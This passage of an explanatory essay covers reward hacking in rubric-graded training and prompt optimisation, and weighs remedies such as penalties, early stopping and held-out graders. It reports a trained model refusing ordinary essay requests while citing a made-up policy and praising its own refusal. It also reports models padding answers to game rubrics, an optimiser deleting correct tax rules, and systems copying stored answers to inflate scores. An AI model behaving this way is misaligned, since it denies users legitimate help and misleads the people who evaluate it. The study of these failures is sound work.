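| χ² penalty | 16.94 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. The difference between their results is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The results are also for the best of several penalty strengths, which a company could identify only by measuring the true reward.

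The choice of what to penalise matters more when a system acts over many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, keeping each dose close to the base policy's didn't improve the patient's health, because small changes in dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Limiting how often the patient reached unusual states worked much better.

To use the theorem for Y\*, a company would need to know the correlation between its scores and the idealised judgement. It can estimate this correlation from richer labels, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as those labels.

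### Training against a checklist

Researchers have since found similar patterns with current graders. Many developers now train models using rubrics. A grader checks each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, using a grader model that scored its answers against rubrics. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. At regular checkpoints, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader had just started to mark as met and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

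This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, though of the same kinds, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader kept improving.

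The researchers then had the panel compare the trained model with the original, once with the rubric and once without. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate and 2.91 points less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on including content, so training rewarded the model mainly for adding more.

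These failures occur at different links. A better grader brought S closer to Y, the correct application of the rubric, but it couldn't bring Y closer to Y\*, because the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces some of the damage to the way rubrics add up points. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria, one of which is urgent advice at the start. A reply that meets only the other nine scores 0.9 and beats a reply that gives the urgent advice and meets seven others, which scores 0.8. In the paper's main experiment, training raised a small model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which the training didn't use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians'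 criteria for the case.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. The physician-based score rose from 26.0 to 36.8 when the reward gave credit for a group of criteria only if an answer met all of them, and included conditions that cancel the credit. This was still well below the untrained model's score. A language model applied the physicians' criteria, so physicians themselves might have judged the answers differently.

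### A success that wasn't

A stronger grader checks the result in all of these experiments. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when that grader has its own weaknesses in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller graders to imitate it, some of which gave a score immediately while others reasoned first.

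Models trained with graders that didn't reason showed the familiar pattern, whatever the grader's size: the training score approached its maximum of 9 while the gold score rose and then fell. Models trained with reasoning graders seemed to escape this pattern, because their gold scores kept rising. Ordinary agreement checks wouldn't have predicted the difference, because the largest grader without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly better than the smallest successful reasoning grader did (0.88 compared with 0.86).

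The researchers read the answers and found that one of the best-scoring models had stopped helping users. Asked for an essay on personal habits, it refused, cited a made-up policy against such essays, and added a note praising its refusal. It did much the same in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge kept scoring such answers highly even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them.

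The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training and that compares answers in the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard. This 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% on that section, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. From the scores alone, the training would seem to have worked extremely well.

### Rewriting prompts

A company can also optimise a system without retraining it, by having a language model repeatedly rewrite the system's instructions and keeping the version that scores best. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of doing this, mostly on legal and commercial documents.

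In one case, a grader compared the system's explanations with a reviewer's. Optimisation raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding problems. The optimiser had only added instructions to fill the explanations with terms the grader rewarded. In another case, a software fault had labelled contracts without required tax clauses as compliant. When the system correctly flagged such a contract, the grader marked this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the instructions.

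S failed in the first case and Y failed in the second. Recalibrating the grader against more labels with the same fault would have made the second failure worse.

The surrounding software can fail too. In an early test, the optimiser replaced a grader's rubric with a placeholder, so the grader stopped giving scores in the expected format. The program recorded a 3 out of 5 whenever it couldn't read a score. A constant 3 was closer to the average human score than the original grader's mix of 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program chose the broken version as the best. Some systems also found stored answers from earlier runs and copied them. One scored 100% with access to the files, but only 68.1% without it.

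Wahi's field report has no comparison group, and its smallest test set has nine cases, so it is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they happen.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The standard remedy is to limit how far a system moves from its starting point. This worked in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment, but Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. Liu and colleagues found that such a limit didn't prevent overoptimisation with graders that don't reason. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger penalty restored the physician-based score only once the model had stopped learning. A limit reduces the damage, but often by giving up some of the improvement.

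Early stopping has more direct support, provided the company can tell when to stop. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a stronger grader scored an 8-billion-parameter model every 20 training steps. On medical questions, the stronger grader's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

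The remedy tested in that paper was to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. On science questions, this reduced the fall to between 16 and 18 points. The peaks were about the same with and without the remedy, so keeping the version from the peak would have been better than training to the end with the remedy.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal than paying for a stronger grader, which is how differently the model would answer if it could see the rubric. In their runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. But in Liu and colleagues' work, the gold judge's scores never started to fall, so no stopping rule based on them would have helped.

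Using several graders helps if they make different mistakes. In the best-of-16 example, averaging four graders with independent errors raises the winner's true quality from 1.25 to 1.58. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, it rises only to 1.33. The title of a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, states that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

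Refreshing the labels makes sense in theory, because the company would be checking the answers the assistant gives now instead of those it gave before training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics during training as a next step, but I know of less direct evidence for this than for the other remedies. New labels from the same hurried clinicians would repeat their old mistakes, so at least some of the new labels should be richer.

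A held-out grader, which the company never uses for training, helps detect failures specific to the training grader. It's much less useful when both graders have the same weakness, as GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 did. Reading a few dozen of the highest-scoring answers takes little time and would have exposed the fake refusals at once. As with richer labels, the company shouldn't rely on it to choose between versions.

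Wahi's preferred remedy is to let simple programmed checks overrule the grader. They can reject a new prompt that changes the output format, or raise an alarm when a system passes a test case that no honest system could pass. Wahi credits such checks with catching 13 changes, but six of these were drops in the pass rate, which depends on a model grader in some of the tests. Another was the placeholder case, which a person caught by Wahi's own account. The argument for the checks is still good, because persuasive wording in an output can't change the result of a program that checks whether a field is missing.

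But such rules are proxies too. The health company could have fixed the stretching-first answer by requiring every reply about calf pain after a flight to advise seeing a doctor in its first two sentences. If the company then rewarded early warnings in general, the assistant might open its replies about stiff necks and blisters with the same advice, and users would soon learn to skip the first two sentences.
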